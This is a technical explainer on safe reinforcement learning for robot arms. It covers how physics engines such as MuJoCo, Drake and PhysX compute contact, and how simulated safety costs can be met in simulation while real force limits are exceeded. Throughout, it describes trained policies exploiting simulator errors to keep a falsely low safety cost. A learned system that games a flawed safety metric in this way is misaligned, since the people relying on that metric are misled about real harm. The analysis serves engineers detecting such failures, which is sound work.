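# Robot policies that satisfy a simulator's safety metric but not real-world safety

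## Safety limits in simulated training and three ways they mislead

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. The robot tries actions, a program scores the results with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour to make high rewards more common. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. Training produces a policy, the learned rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does.

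Robots often do this learning in a physics simulator, a program that computes how the robot and the things around it would move. An arm learning to reach along a shelf will break a lot of glass before it gets good, but simulated glass costs nothing to replace. Modern simulators are also fast, compressing hours of real-world experience into minutes on a consumer graphics card (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025, *SPiDR*). Engineers can run thousands of simulated robots at once and repeat an experiment at will, whereas real data collection has to wait for hardware and people (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026, *The Reality Gap in Robotics*).

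Many engineers limit simulated harm during training, for example by capping the number of collisions or the amount of contact force. A policy can stay within that limit throughout training and still exceed it on real hardware, because the simulator also produced the measurements of harm.

### A budget for harm

Reward on its own handles safety badly, since a fast enough reach can earn back the points lost on a broken jar. Safe reinforcement learning therefore keeps a second number. At every step the simulator computes a safety cost, which stands for harm, and training has to hold the expected total of that cost within a fixed budget while it pushes the reward up. The formal name for the problem is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, whatever came before. In symbols:

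maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J(π) is its expected total reward over a run, C(π) is its expected total safety cost, and d is the budget. As and colleagues discount both totals by multiplying each reward or cost that arrives t steps into the run by γ^t, where γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.99, a collision 100 steps in counts 0.37 times as much as one at the start.

The rest of this section uses the example of a robot arm that has to reach past a glass jar on a shelf and pick up a tin behind it. Reward rises as the gripper nears the tin. The safety limit is a contact force of 150 newtons (N), roughly the weight of 15 kilograms. At each step the cost is 1 if the reported contact force on the arm exceeds 150 N, and 0 otherwise. The budget for the expected total cost of a reach is 0.1. Ignoring discounting, this means that at most one reach in ten can contain any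 over-limit step. The budget doesn't limit how far a step exceeds 150 N, because 151 N and 1,500 N both add a cost of 1. Researchers compare policies in roughly this way. *ContactRL* (2025) reports the maximum force on a human hand and the number of safety violations over 1,000 simulated episodes.

The 150 N figure is illustrative. It matches the limit for clamping a person's neck or upper arm in DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers. Delicate objects need far lower limits; *ReForce* (2026) uses 1 N for a paper cup, a value found by repeated trials. The jar in the example is made of thick glass, and a 150 N push spread over a broad area does not break it.

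### The sim-to-real gap and domain randomization

No simulator copies the world exactly. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the mismatch between the simulator and the real world from the difference in a policy's results across the two. Here, "sim-to-real gap" means the difference in results, which they measure as the absolute difference in expected reward. For a safety limit, it also matters whether the simulated or the real cost is higher. If the real cost is lower, the robot is more cautious than necessary. If the simulated cost is within the budget but the real cost exceeds it, the result is simulator-only safety.

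The gap between simulation and reality also depends on the policy as much as on the simulator. Errors in contact physics don't affect an arm that never touches anything, for instance. A simulator's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the gap. For example, in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned 18 copies of a neural network that simulates a four-legged robot. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, yet policies from 13 of them failed in a separate physics model.

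Engineers usually address the gap between simulation and reality with domain randomization. They train a policy across many simulators, each with randomly drawn physical parameters, hoping that a policy that works in all of them will also work in reality. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes visual randomization, which varies properties such as lighting and texture, from dynamics randomization, which varies masses, joint friction and contact forces. Robot hands have learned to handle objects in simulations with random sizes, masses and friction, and have then handled real objects.

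Under a safety limit, though, plain randomization constrains only an average. The policy must satisfy E[C_ξ(π)] ≤ d, where ξ is one random draw of the parameters and E is the average over draws. According to As and colleagues, this average can underestimate the real cost. Suppose the budget d is 0.1 and the simulators use ten equally likely values for the friction under the jar. If the policy incurs no cost with nine of them and a cost of 1 per reach with the tenth, the average is exactly 0.1 and the policy passes. If the real shelf has the tenth value, the real cost is ten times the budget. Randomization also covers only the parameters that somebody chose to vary, so varying the friction does not correct a force reading that omits half the force. According to *Physical AI* (2026), this limit remains even when the range adapts during training.

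### Dynamics error, readout error and proxy error

The arm can break the jar while its simulated cost stays at zero, and it can do so for quite different reasons.

The first way a safety limit can mislead is through a dynamics error, in which simulated bodies move differently from real ones. In the simulator, the forearm brushes the jar, the jar slides aside, and the force peaks at 40 N. The real jar slides a little and then jams against the side wall of the shelf, and the force climbs past 300 N. Such jamming is common in tight spaces. In *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (Brouwer, Citron and colleagues, 2025), a robot reached into a packed cabinet, where objects jammed against the wall and produced large forces. The simulator's 40 N is accurate for the simulated collision, but that collision will not happen in reality. Dynamics errors are likely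 during contact because, as Aljalbout and colleagues explain, simulators run fast by replacing deforming surfaces and changing friction with simplified contact laws.

A readout error arises after the physics is computed. The simulated motion may be accurate, but the simulator reports a contact or force that differs from the one its own physics produced. Suppose the forearm is wedged between the jar and a shelf divider, with the jar pushing on it with 200 N from the left and the divider with 190 N from the right. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.sensors.contact_sensor.contact_sensor* shows that a common kind of reading gives one net normal force per body, so the opposing pushes cancel and the reported force is 10 N. The same code can report forces against chosen objects separately, so the mistake is the engineer's choice to feed the net value into the cost, not a bug in the sensor. Other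 readings are themselves wrong. NVIDIA's *Omniverse Physics and PhysX SDK Limitations*, which lists known problems in the company's PhysX physics engine, records that one family of force sensors "reported incorrect/implausible values for many use cases" and marks it for removal.

Neural-network simulators can have the same split. In the system Singh audited, one network predicts the robot's motion and another predicts foot contacts and falls. The designers trained the motion network on its own eight-step forecasts, but trained the contact network only on true states. A simulated robot can therefore fall over realistically without triggering the fall signal.

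In a proxy error, the physics and the reading are both right, but the safety cost does not track the harm it stands for. The arm presses on the jar with 120 N, in the simulator and in reality, but through a bolt head with an area of half a square centimetre. The resulting pressure of 240 N per square centimetre cracks the glass. Industrial safety rules address this by limiting pressure as well as force. DGUV gives pressure limits of 190 and 220 N per square centimetre at two points on the upper arm alongside the 150 N force limit, and a robot that exceeds either kind of limit fails. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the current international standard, ISO 10218-2:2025, keeps both kinds of limit, with pressure limits mainly for sharp edges and force limits for large areas of contact.

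Even pressure measures only part of what makes contact safe. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines force safety as an envelope over time, with bounds on the size of the force, its rate of change and its impulse (force multiplied by duration). Brouwer and colleagues drove their robot into a plastic cup and a cardboard tea box until each broke. They set two thresholds, 6 N for the peak at any one point and 26 N for the net force on the tool, because neither sensor detected everything. Some harm also involves very little force. If an arm nudges the jar to the edge of the shelf with 5 N, the next small touch is enough to knock it off and break it. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) counts such loss of recoverability as a safety failure in its own right.

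A touch sensor on the real forearm, where it meets the jar, would distinguish these cases. In the jam and wedge cases, it would measure well over 150 N, so the real cost exceeds the budget and the policy was safe only in the simulator. In the bolt-head case, it would measure 120 N, the same as the simulator, even though the jar cracked. This is a proxy error, which better physics cannot fix, so someone has to rewrite the cost.

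### When a low cost counts as exploitation

A low simulated cost that rests on an error is worrying, but it does not yet show that training went looking for the error, so to speak. The term exploitation needs a stricter test, and the test is a counterfactual. Take the finished policy, correct the simulator error, change nothing else, and run the policy again. If its expected cost now rises above the budget, its compliance depended on the error:

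C_sim(π) ≤ d < C_corrected(π)

Reading the forces from the jar and the divider separately corrects the problem with the wedged forearm. The 200 N push then counts toward the cost, which rises from 0 to at least 1 for an arm that wedges itself on every reach.

Training must also have selected the behaviour partly because of the error, meaning that the policy met the flawed situation during training and received a falsely low cost there. This can be checked by retraining from scratch in the corrected simulator several times, since training runs differ by chance. If the arm no longer wedges itself, the error was probably sustaining the behaviour. If it still does, there is another explanation, perhaps a constraint too weakly enforced to matter. *Real-IKEA* (2026) applies a related idea to drawers and handles, aiming to show that accurate contact geometry and calibrated resistance lead training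 to different strategies. *ConCent* (2026) ties the simulator to contacts from a real demonstration, so that training cannot exploit contacts that never occur in reality.

Aljalbout and colleagues write of policies "abusing modeling inaccuracies", but this requires no intent. The optimiser runs the policy, adds up reward and cost, and shifts the policy's parameters towards whatever scored well. It does not distinguish between low costs due to safe behaviour and low costs due to errors in the contact code. This is enough to produce selection bias, the tendency of such a search to land on favourable errors.

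Under the definition, a policy that is merely unlucky in transfer has not exploited a simulator error. Suppose the arm breaks a jar in its first week of real work. The team finds that the simulated friction was off, corrects it, and sees the expected cost rise from 0.04 to 0.07. That is still within the budget of 0.1, so the policy did not exploit this error. Something else may have gone wrong, but not necessarily. A budget of 0.1 allows an over-limit contact in up to one reach in ten, so a single broken jar is weak evidence that the real cost exceeds it.

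When a policy was evaluated in a faulty engine but not trained there, it is harder to say whether it exploited the error, because the error can still decide its score. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark where robots put a can into a basket. The benchmark's scripted demonstration failed on 22 starting scenes. In 16 of them the simulator had thrown an object out at a contact, and 13 of the failures became successes when the researchers replayed the same actions with a cap on how fast the engine pushes overlapping bodies apart. Nobody trained the script, so it cannot have exploited the error. Nor has a hand-written arm path that happens to wedge the forearm and gets a reading of 10 N. The path is safe only in the simulator, but nobody selected it for that reading. If a team scores fifty candidate paths in that engine and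 keeps the one with the best safety score, the chosen path does count as exploiting the error, because a person who chooses by a faulty score is selecting for it just as an optimiser would.

The example of the thrown can also shows an error that makes the simulator too strict. In one episode, a learned policy set the can down correctly, but within a single physics step the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second with no part of the robot touching it. PhysX had computed a false overlap between the can and the basket wall and moved the can in response, so this is a dynamics error, although it began in contact detection. With a corrected threshold, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before. A false contact like this would raise a safety cost, and correcting it would lower the cost, so by the counterfactual test this is not exploitation.

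Strict errors can still cause harm by steering the policy towards lenient ones. NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations* warns that reported joint forces can be excessively high under certain solver settings. If an error like that penalises a safe path to the left of the jar, the optimiser will send the arm to the right, where the simulator may undercount force and so give the path too low a penalty.

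## How physics engines compute contact

A physics engine advances the simulation in steps of roughly one to ten milliseconds. In each step it finds the bodies that touch, estimates how far they overlap, computes forces from the overlap, balances all the contact forces against one another, and moves the bodies to their next positions. Every stage makes approximations to save time, and each approximation lets simulated bodies behave in ways that real ones can't.

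Robot learning relies heavily on four physics engines: Drake, an open-source robotics toolkit; MuJoCo, which is popular with reinforcement learning researchers; Bullet, which began in computer graphics and animation; and PhysX, NVIDIA's engine, which Isaac Lab uses. They differ most in how they compute contact. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) compares Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet, assuming that all three compute contact-free motion identically.

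### Finding the bodies that touch

A shelf scene with 200 shapes has 19,900 pairs that could collide, too many to check in detail at every step. Engines therefore run a quick test on bounding boxes first and check in detail only the pairs whose boxes overlap. They also skip some pairs by rule. According to MuJoCo's *Computation*, the engine by default ignores contact between a robot link and the link it is attached to, because the joint would otherwise count as a permanent collision. A simulated forearm can therefore fold into its own upper arm unless joint limits prevent it, and a policy can learn to reach around a jar using a pose that would jam the real arm.

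The detailed check runs fastest on convex shapes, which have no dents or hollows. MuJoCo replaces a hollow mesh with its convex hull, the shape that shrink-wrap would make around it, but still draws the original. An open jar therefore looks hollow, but the engine treats it as solid, and a fingertip can rest on the empty space across its mouth. Newton, a newer engine that can run MuJoCo as one of its solvers, makes the same substitution automatically (Newton's *MuJoCo Integration*).

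Hulls can also lose detail. NVIDIA limits convex hulls on the graphics processor to 64 vertices and 64 faces, so the hull of a detailed forearm may omit a small feature such as the bolt head that cracked the jar. A policy could then drag that part of the arm along the glass without any simulated contact. Engineers can instead build the object from several convex pieces, which slows the simulation. The result may behave differently from a single hull with the same vertices, because PhysX checks each piece separately.

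According to MuJoCo's modelling guide, when a step needs more contacts than the allotted memory can hold, the engine issues a warning, leaves out the rest and continues. If memory runs out while the engine is setting up the force calculation, it turns off its contact solver for that step. The default allotment covers 100 contacts and 500 scalar constraints in the worst case. An arm that pushes through the objects on a crowded shelf creates many more contacts than one that moves carefully between them, so the simulator is more likely to leave out some of its contacts.

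### Estimating penetration

Real solids deform when they press together. Most physics engines keep bodies rigid, let them overlap, and use the depth of the overlap, called the penetration depth δ, in place of the deformation. A few engines forbid overlap altogether. Drake's *Compliant Point Contact* defines penetration depth as the length of the smallest displacement that would leave two intersecting bodies just touching.

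Describing an overlap by its depth alone discards its shape. A bolt head and a broad plate that sink equally far into the jar receive the same force if they have the same stiffness. The contact has no area, so the engine can't compute a pressure, and a safety metric meant to detect the cracked jar would lack the data it needs. Drake also offers hydroelastic contact, which assigns a pressure to every point inside a soft body, finds the surface where the two bodies' pressures are equal, and adds up the pressure over that surface. Drake's developers recommend this model unless a user has other requirements, such as speed.

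A single contact point also supports a box badly, since the box can rock about it. MuJoCo can reduce the rocking by returning several points for flat surfaces. Twisting is harder to prevent, because a force through one point cannot resist a spin about that point. Acosta and colleagues found that Cassie, a two-legged robot, twisted more on some simulated landings than on the real ones, possibly because its real feet touched the ground over a patch. MuJoCo can add separate friction that resists twisting, but the user has to turn it on. Without it, a policy can swivel a jar under one fingertip with almost no resistance.

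A fast-moving body can pass through a thin wall in simulation because the shortest way out of an overlap is not always back the way it came. Suppose a round fingertip with a radius of 10 mm approaches a shelf divider 4 mm thick at 2 m/s. At 120 steps per second, the rate in an example from Isaac Sim's *PhysX Configuration*, the fingertip travels 16.7 mm between checks. If one step ends just short of the divider, the fingertip's centre is 12 mm from the middle of the panel, and the next step carries it past the middle. The smallest displacement that removes the overlap now points to the far side, so an engine that uses it pushes the fingertip through the divider. Smaller steps or thicker simulated walls prevent this, and some engines can test the whole path between two positions.

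### From penetration to force

Drake computes the force that pushes two bodies apart from a spring with built-in damping. In the form given by Acosta and colleagues,

f = k(1 + b·δ̇)₊·δ₊

where k is the stiffness, b is the dissipation and δ̇ is the rate at which penetration grows. The subscript + replaces negative values with zero, so contact can push but never pull. For a 10 cm acrylic cube tossed onto a wooden table, the best fit was k = 10,800 N/m and b = 0.4 s/m. At a depth of 1 mm, the law gives

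closing at 0.5 m/s: 10,800 × (1 + 0.2) × 0.001 ≈ 13.0 N

separating at 0.5 m/s: 10,800 × (1 − 0.2) × 0.001 ≈ 8.6 N

Work is force times distance, so the cube loses more energy pushing in against 13.0 N than it regains when 8.6 N pushes it out over the same distance. Over the whole impact, this net loss represents the energy that a real collision turns into heat, sound and permanent dents. The damping term comes from a 1975 paper by Hunt and Crossley, whose law Ramaswamy and Humbert (2023) call the first mathematically valid model of an impact that loses energy.

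By the equation of motion, a body that hits a fixed surface at 0.5 m/s rebounds at about 0.44 m/s, whatever the mass and stiffness. The ratio of these speeds, 0.88, is the coefficient of restitution, and the body loses about 22% of its kinetic energy. With b = 20 s/m, which Drake's documentation gives as a typical value, the same body rebounds at only 0.05 m/s. Drake's defaults are chosen to give almost no bounce, which suits walking and grasping. But a policy can come to depend on a jar staying put after a sharp knock, when a real jar might rebound into its neighbour.

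Stiffness matters even more for a force limit. Ignoring dissipation, the peak force in an impact is v√(mk), where v is the speed, m is the moving mass and k is the contact stiffness. If 4 kg of forearm meets the jar at 0.5 m/s, the peak is 104 N with a stiffness of 10,800 N/m and 329 N with a stiffness of 108,000 N/m. Raising the stiffness therefore takes the same impact from within the 150 N limit to more than twice the limit. Acosta and colleagues write that engineers often choose stiffness to make the simulation fast, and may be only peripherally aware that this makes the simulation less realistic.

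Drake makes the trade-off explicit by letting the user set a "penetration allowance", an acceptable depth of overlap from which the engine computes a stiffness. The documentation suggests 1 mm for handling everyday objects and more for heavy walking robots, and advises users to pick the largest value they can accept. Hydroelastic contact involves a similar compromise. Steel has a stiffness modulus of about 2 × 10¹¹ pascals, but Drake's developers find that 10⁵ to 10⁷ is enough to approximate rigid contact. That may well give the right motion, but a material at least 20,000 times softer than steel is a poor basis for estimating peak force.

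MuJoCo starts from the motion that a contact should produce. Its contacts approximately satisfy

a = d·(−kδ − b·δ̇) + (1 − d)·a₀

Here a is the acceleration that separates the bodies, a₀ is the acceleration they would have without the contact, and k and b are again a stiffness and a damping, in different units from Drake's. The strength d lies between 0 and 1, and MuJoCo keeps it below 1, so every contact gives way a little. With the standard damping, a body at rest sinks in by a₀(1 − d)T², where T is a time constant that sets how quickly the contact corrects an overlap. By default, T is 0.02 seconds and d rises to 0.95, so an object lying on a shelf sinks by less than half a millimetre. If the arm presses a 1 kg jar against a fixed wall with 150 N, a₀ is 150 m/s² and the jar sinks 3 mm into the wall. A policy can use those 3 mm to get through a gap where the real arm would stick.

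Some contacts in MuJoCo are too gentle for other reasons. When users move a simulated human hand with recorded motion data, the engine treats the hand as stationary at each instant and leaves out its speed, so the contact force is too low. MuJoCo's guide recommends attaching an ordinary simulated body to the recorded one, and a safety cost based on touching people would need that fix. The engine also assumes that every material springs back fully before the next touch, but a real foam pad that is still flat from one push cushions the next one less.

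PhysX and Bullet work mainly with impulses, which are forces multiplied by time. An NVIDIA reply in the forum thread *Physx rigid body dynamics resting contact* describes PhysX this way. The engine finds the change in velocity that stops two bodies from moving closer together, and the contact force is the impulse divided by the length of the time step. If the bodies already overlap, PhysX also pushes them apart within the step, up to a maximum speed that the user can set for each body. Clearing a 5 mm overlap in one step of 1/120 second requires a speed of 0.6 m/s. If the maximum speed is high, deep overlaps can fling objects away, as happened to the can in the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues studied. If it is 0.1 m/s, the same 5 mm takes 50 milliseconds to clear, and the objects overlap until then. A policy can exploit a high maximum by wedging the jar until it hops aside, or a low one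 by slipping the jar through a gap that is too small for it.

### Friction that creeps and friction that lifts

In Coulomb's law of friction, the sideways force between two surfaces can reach at most μ times the force pressing them together, where μ is the coefficient of friction. Surfaces that stick can exert any sideways force up to that limit, while sliding surfaces exert exactly the limit. The law therefore has a jump at zero speed, and solvers handle such jumps poorly.

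A common remedy is to smooth the friction law by making friction grow with sliding speed until it reaches its limit, but a stationary object then has no friction. Suppose friction rises linearly to its limit of 6 N at 1 mm/s. A forearm leaning on the jar with 3 N will push it along at 0.5 mm/s, or 3 cm a minute. A policy can therefore clear its path by leaning on the jar for long enough, at a force far below any safety limit. On a real shelf the jar would not move under that force, and the arm would have to push harder or collide with it.

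The version of Drake that Acosta and colleagues tested used a smoothed law of this kind. Objects in MuJoCo creep for a different reason. According to MuJoCo's guide, the contact model allows slow slippage "by design", because without it the engine could not calculate the forces behind a given motion. Users can reduce the slip with one setting, or stop it with an extra calculation called the noslip solver, which sometimes makes scenes with many interacting contacts unstable. Acosta and colleagues describe heavy softening in MuJoCo as producing "viscous slip", in which surfaces slide past each other as if separated by thick oil.

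Sliding in MuJoCo can also lift objects off the surface. To make its equations easy to solve, the engine drops the rule that a contact force must vanish as soon as two bodies start to separate. The simplified equations tie sideways motion to upward motion, so an object has to rise slightly before it can slide, and it may then slide with a small gap beneath it. MuJoCo's developers reply that the effect is numerically small and that an object resting in a soft surface really does rise when pushed. This defence is fair for rubber and foam but weaker for a glass jar on a steel shelf. A policy that slides objects quickly can end up relying on a gap that does not exist in the real world.

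Friction can also depend on direction. The permitted combinations of pressing and sideways force form a cone, which MuJoCo by default replaces with a four-sided pyramid. This can make the friction limit differ considerably between directions, although Genesis' *Rigid Collision Resolution*, the documentation of another engine with a similar solver, calls the difference slight. If the pyramid fits inside the cone, the limit along a diagonal is μ/√2 times the pressing force, 29% lower than along an axis, so pushing the jar diagonally takes less force. MuJoCo's guide recommends trying the round cone, which is slower but closer to reality.

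Engines also simplify the friction coefficients. When two materials meet, MuJoCo normally uses the larger of their two values of μ, so a slippery jar in a rubber gripper is simulated with rubber's coefficient. A policy can then learn a grip too light to hold the real jar. According to Drake's *Discrete Models for Simulation*, Drake's step-by-step mode has no separate coefficient for starting to slide. A real jar that needs 6 N to start sliding and 4 N to keep sliding will start at 4 N in the simulator. Acosta and colleagues found that using separate coefficients did not improve accuracy for their cube, but the cube was already moving when it landed.

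### Solving all contacts together

The engine cannot compute these forces one at a time. When the forearm presses the jar against a divider, the force on one side of the jar depends on the force on the other. Under strict rules for contact and friction, finding a consistent set of forces is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Engines therefore either change the problem or stop before fully solving it.

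MuJoCo changes the problem to a convex one, which has a single best solution that standard methods find quickly. Its default solver usually needs about five iterations. The version of Drake that Acosta and colleagues tested used the TAMSI solver, which had to converge at every step. Drake's developers now prefer SAP, which is also convex. *Irrotational Contact Fields* (Castro, Han and Masterjohn, 2023) extends this approach to the damped spring law above and reports that the method handles a wide range of stiffness, which weakens one reason for modelling hard objects as soft.

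Bullet uses projected Gauss-Seidel, which corrects one contact at a time and sweeps through the list repeatedly. According to Acosta and colleagues, when it reaches its maximum number of sweeps, it returns its current forces and relies on a spring-like correction for the remaining overlap.

Stopping the solver early can make it underestimate a large force. Suppose a 10 kg arm moving at 0.5 m/s hits a 0.5 kg jar that already touches a rigid wall, and nothing bounces. Both should stop. The solver first handles the contact between arm and jar, which leaves both moving at 0.476 m/s. It then handles the contact between jar and wall, which stops only the jar. Each sweep multiplies the arm's speed by 10/10.5, so after ten sweeps the arm is still moving at 0.31 m/s. The contact has delivered only 39% of the impulse needed to stop it. At 120 steps per second, the engine would report 232 N for that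 step instead of 600 N. If the arm and jar had equal mass, ten sweeps would leave only about a thousandth of the original speed. The error is therefore much larger when a heavy arm presses a light object against a wall, which is a case that a force limit is meant to prevent.

PhysX also offers projected Gauss-Seidel, but Isaac Sim now defaults to a variant called temporal Gauss-Seidel. According to NVIDIA's documentation, as quoted by a user in the forum thread *Differences between PGS ad TGS solvers*, the variant converges much better, handles unequal masses better and adds less spurious energy when pushing bodies apart. It also handles friction in every round, while the older method by default handles it only in the last three. If the older solver stops before it converges, an object may therefore slide more easily than it should for its friction coefficient.

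NVIDIA's *Migrating From PhysX SDK 5.2 to 5.3* explains that before version 5.3, PhysX silently converted any velocity iterations beyond four into position iterations. A team that asked for 10 of each got 16 position iterations and 4 velocity iterations, and the same settings file can produce different behaviour after an upgrade. Users cannot easily check for convergence, since NVIDIA advises them not to rely on the solver error that PhysX reports. MuJoCo has an optional check that recomputes the forces from the motion and records any mismatch.

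### Advancing time

With the forces settled, the engine updates the velocity of each body and uses the new velocity to update its position:

v_new = v + h·a

q_new = q + h·v_new

Here q is the position, a is the acceleration and h is the time step. MuJoCo's developers describe the time step as perhaps the most important setting a user can adjust. If it is too long, a body in stiff contact sinks in too far, receives too large a push, and leaves with more energy than it had before the contact. In mild cases this gives a policy extra energy from the floor, and in severe cases the simulation becomes numerically unstable.

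Engines avoid blow-ups partly by softening contacts. MuJoCo normally keeps the time constant T at no less than twice the step. Suppose an engineer sets T to 4 milliseconds with a step of 2 milliseconds, then doubles the step to speed up training. The engine raises T to 8 milliseconds, which quadruples the penetration at rest and roughly halves the peak force of an impact. A policy that was over its force limit may now be within it, even though the robot and the jar are the same. MuJoCo's advice on speed is to use the longest step at which the simulation never, or very rarely, blows up, but the forces can still be inaccurate at that step.

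Acosta and colleagues simulated their cube at 1,480 steps per second and found that shorter steps did not improve the results of any of the three engines. Isaac Sim's example setting is 120 steps per second, about a twelfth as many. In September 2026 MuJoCo gained a new integrator, still under development, that stays stable with contacts of any stiffness. When a contact is too stiff for the step, the integrator substitutes the stiffest bounce-free spring that the step can handle, so the contact is softer than the user specified.

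Resuming a simulation partway through can also change a contact. PhysX carries some contact data from one step to the next but cannot save it, so a run resumed in the middle of a contact may not match the original. NVIDIA recommends starting from the beginning instead. An engineer who reloads the moment before a collision to examine the force may therefore see a different force than in the original run.

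When positions, velocities or accelerations become invalid or extremely large, MuJoCo automatically resets the scene and logs a warning. Unless the training program counts this reset as a failure, a policy that destabilizes the simulation during a collision starts again with the objects it hit back in their initial state.

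## How contact becomes a safety cost

After each step, the physics engine lists the contacts it found and, if the user requests them, the forces at those contacts. A few lines of code turn this information into a safety cost. That cost is the training algorithm's only information about the harm in a collision, so a mistake in those lines can distort training as badly as a mistake in the physics.

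### Common contact costs

The simplest contact cost is a flag that is 1 if the arm touches a forbidden object during a step and 0 otherwise. A contact count adds 1 for every contact point, so an arm that lies against the jar at four points gets four times the cost of an arm that touches it at one. A peak-force limit compares the largest reported force with a threshold, such as the 150 N for the arm and the jar. An impulse cost adds up force over time to measure how much momentum the collision transferred.

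A speed limit adds to the safety cost when the robot moves too fast, whether or not it hits anything. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) uses one for four simulated walking and hopping robots. Each step above the speed threshold adds 1 to the cost, which is limited to 25 per episode. For two of the robots, only forward speed counts, so they could move backwards at any speed without adding to the cost.

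These costs rely on the simulator to different degrees. Engines compute speed fairly reliably, but a slow arm can still crush a jar. A contact flag depends mainly on whether the engine detects the contact. Allowing no flagged contacts is also very cautious, since a robot that never touches a person cannot press on them too hard. But an arm working among crowded jars will have to touch some of them, so its engineers need to measure how hard it pushes. That measurement also depends on the contact stiffness, the solver and the time step.

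### Safety Gym's cost, line by line

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced Safety Gym, a set of 18 benchmark tasks in which simulated robots move around obstacles in MuJoCo. They built it to compare training algorithms, and they expected training to move eventually into the real world because people and other complex systems are hard to simulate. Safety Gym's costs show how a typical contact cost works, but they are not predictions of damage.

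Some obstacles are vases, which represent fragile objects. *engine.py*, Safety Gym's main source file, defines each vase as a box 20 cm wide with a density of 0.001. If the units are kilograms and metres, the vase has a mass of 8 milligrams, roughly a thousandth of the mass of the air it displaces. A robot can push it aside with almost no force, so a force limit would rarely detect a collision. Safety Gym scores touch and movement instead.

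The full cost function appears in the copy of Safety Gym that zifanwu (2024) published with *CAL*, the code for a later paper on safe reinforcement learning. Suppose a robot pushes one vase at four contact points, so that it slides at 0.3 m/s. A second vase, which the first one has knocked, slides away at 0.2 m/s. With the default prices, the function does the following:

1. It has MuJoCo recompute the positions and contacts. Otherwise the contact list could be one time step out of date, as MuJoCo's documentation explains.
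2. It sets the vase contact cost to 0.
3. It goes through the contact list and adds 1 for each contact between a vase and the robot. The four points bring the cost to 4. Contact between the two vases adds nothing.
4. It skips the charge for moving a vase from its starting place, because the default price is 0 per metre.
5. It adds the speed of every vase that moves at 0.0001 m/s or more, here 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. A comment in the code notes that spinning should count too, but it doesn't yet.
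6. It adds the parts together, for a total of 4.5.
7. It replaces any total above zero with 1.

The last line removes most of the information. A robot that brushes a single vase also gets a cost of 1 for that step, so the episode's total counts the steps with any cost and reflects little of their severity. Leaning gently on a vase for 30 steps adds the same cost as a violent knock that leaves it sliding for 30 steps.

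The speed threshold in line 5 is there because MuJoCo's soft contacts let a vase sink slightly into the floor, which would otherwise incur a cost before the robot had done anything. Safety Gym also starts each vase 0.04 mm lower, the amount of sinking its developers measured, and stops with an error if the cost isn't zero at the start of an episode.

Brief contact can also go uncounted because Safety Gym, by default, runs ten physics steps for each action and calls the cost function only after the tenth. If the robot touches a vase and loses contact within the first nine steps, the contact cost is zero, although the vase's movement may still add a cost. Pillars don't move, so a robot that bounces off one within those nine steps incurs no cost for the collision.

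A simulation failure can also be left out of the total cost. If MuJoCo raises an error during an episode, the program ends the episode with a reward of −10 and records a cost of 1 under a separate name, but never calls the cost function. A training program that reads only the usual total cost and treats a missing value as zero will count that step as safe.

Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, keeps the same kinds of cost. Safety-Gymnasium's *FreeGeom* describes costs for touching a vase, displacing it and setting it moving, which apply at different levels. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, level 1 of the navigation task contains one vase, which the robot can sense but can hit without incurring a cost. Level 2 contains ten vases and adds costs for touching them and setting them moving. A policy trained at level 1 may therefore get a perfect safety score even if it habitually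 drives through vases, a proxy error that is evident from the task description.

### How stiffness and sampling decide a force limit

A force limit seems closer to real harm than a flag, but its result can depend on numbers that engineers chose for other reasons. Suppose an arm with an effective mass m of 2 kg hits the jar at a speed v of 0.5 m/s, and the contact acts as an undamped linear spring of stiffness k. The peak force is v√(km), as before, and the force rises and falls as half a sine wave, with

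contact time = π√(m/k)

impulse = 2mv

| | k = 10,000 N/m | k = 1,000,000 N/m |
|---|---|---|
| Peak force | 71 N | 707 N |
| Contact time | 44 ms | 4.4 ms |
| Impulse | 2 N·s | 2 N·s |
| Deepest penetration | 7.1 mm | 0.7 mm |

The peak force reaches the 150 N limit at a stiffness of 45,000 N/m, so an engineer who picks a lower value to speed up the solver also makes the safety metric count this collision as safe.

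Raising the stiffness to a realistic value makes the impact easy to miss. At MuJoCo's default time step of 2 ms, a program that reads the cost after every ten physics steps samples the contact once every 20 ms. The soft impact lasts long enough for at least two readings. The stiff impact lasts only 4.4 ms, so the chance that a reading falls within it is about 22%, assuming that impacts occur at random moments between readings. The force exceeds 150 N for only 3.8 ms, so the chance of recording a violation is about 19%.

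With the budget of 0.1 from the jar example, the policy would pass even if the arm hit the jar at 707 N on every second reach, because the measured cost would average 0.5 × 0.19, or just under 0.1.

Recording the largest force across all physics steps, not just the last, mostly solves this if the steps are short enough to resolve the impact, but many simulations use longer steps. Suppose the same arm stops instantly against a fixed jar in PhysX, which averages the impulse over the time step. An impulse of 1 N·s is reported as 120 N at 120 steps per second and 200 N at 200 steps per second, so whether the arm meets the limit depends only on the time step.

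Impulse costs avoid much of this trouble because the total momentum transferred hardly depends on the stiffness or the time step. But they give the two collisions in the table the same score, even though a glass jar could survive 71 N and shatter at 707 N. An engineer who wants to limit breakage still needs the peak force, which requires a stiffness checked against real contact.

### The Ant and Humanoid forces that read zero

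All of this assumes that the simulator reports the forces it computed. For several years, two of the most widely used reinforcement learning tasks did not report them under newer versions of MuJoCo.

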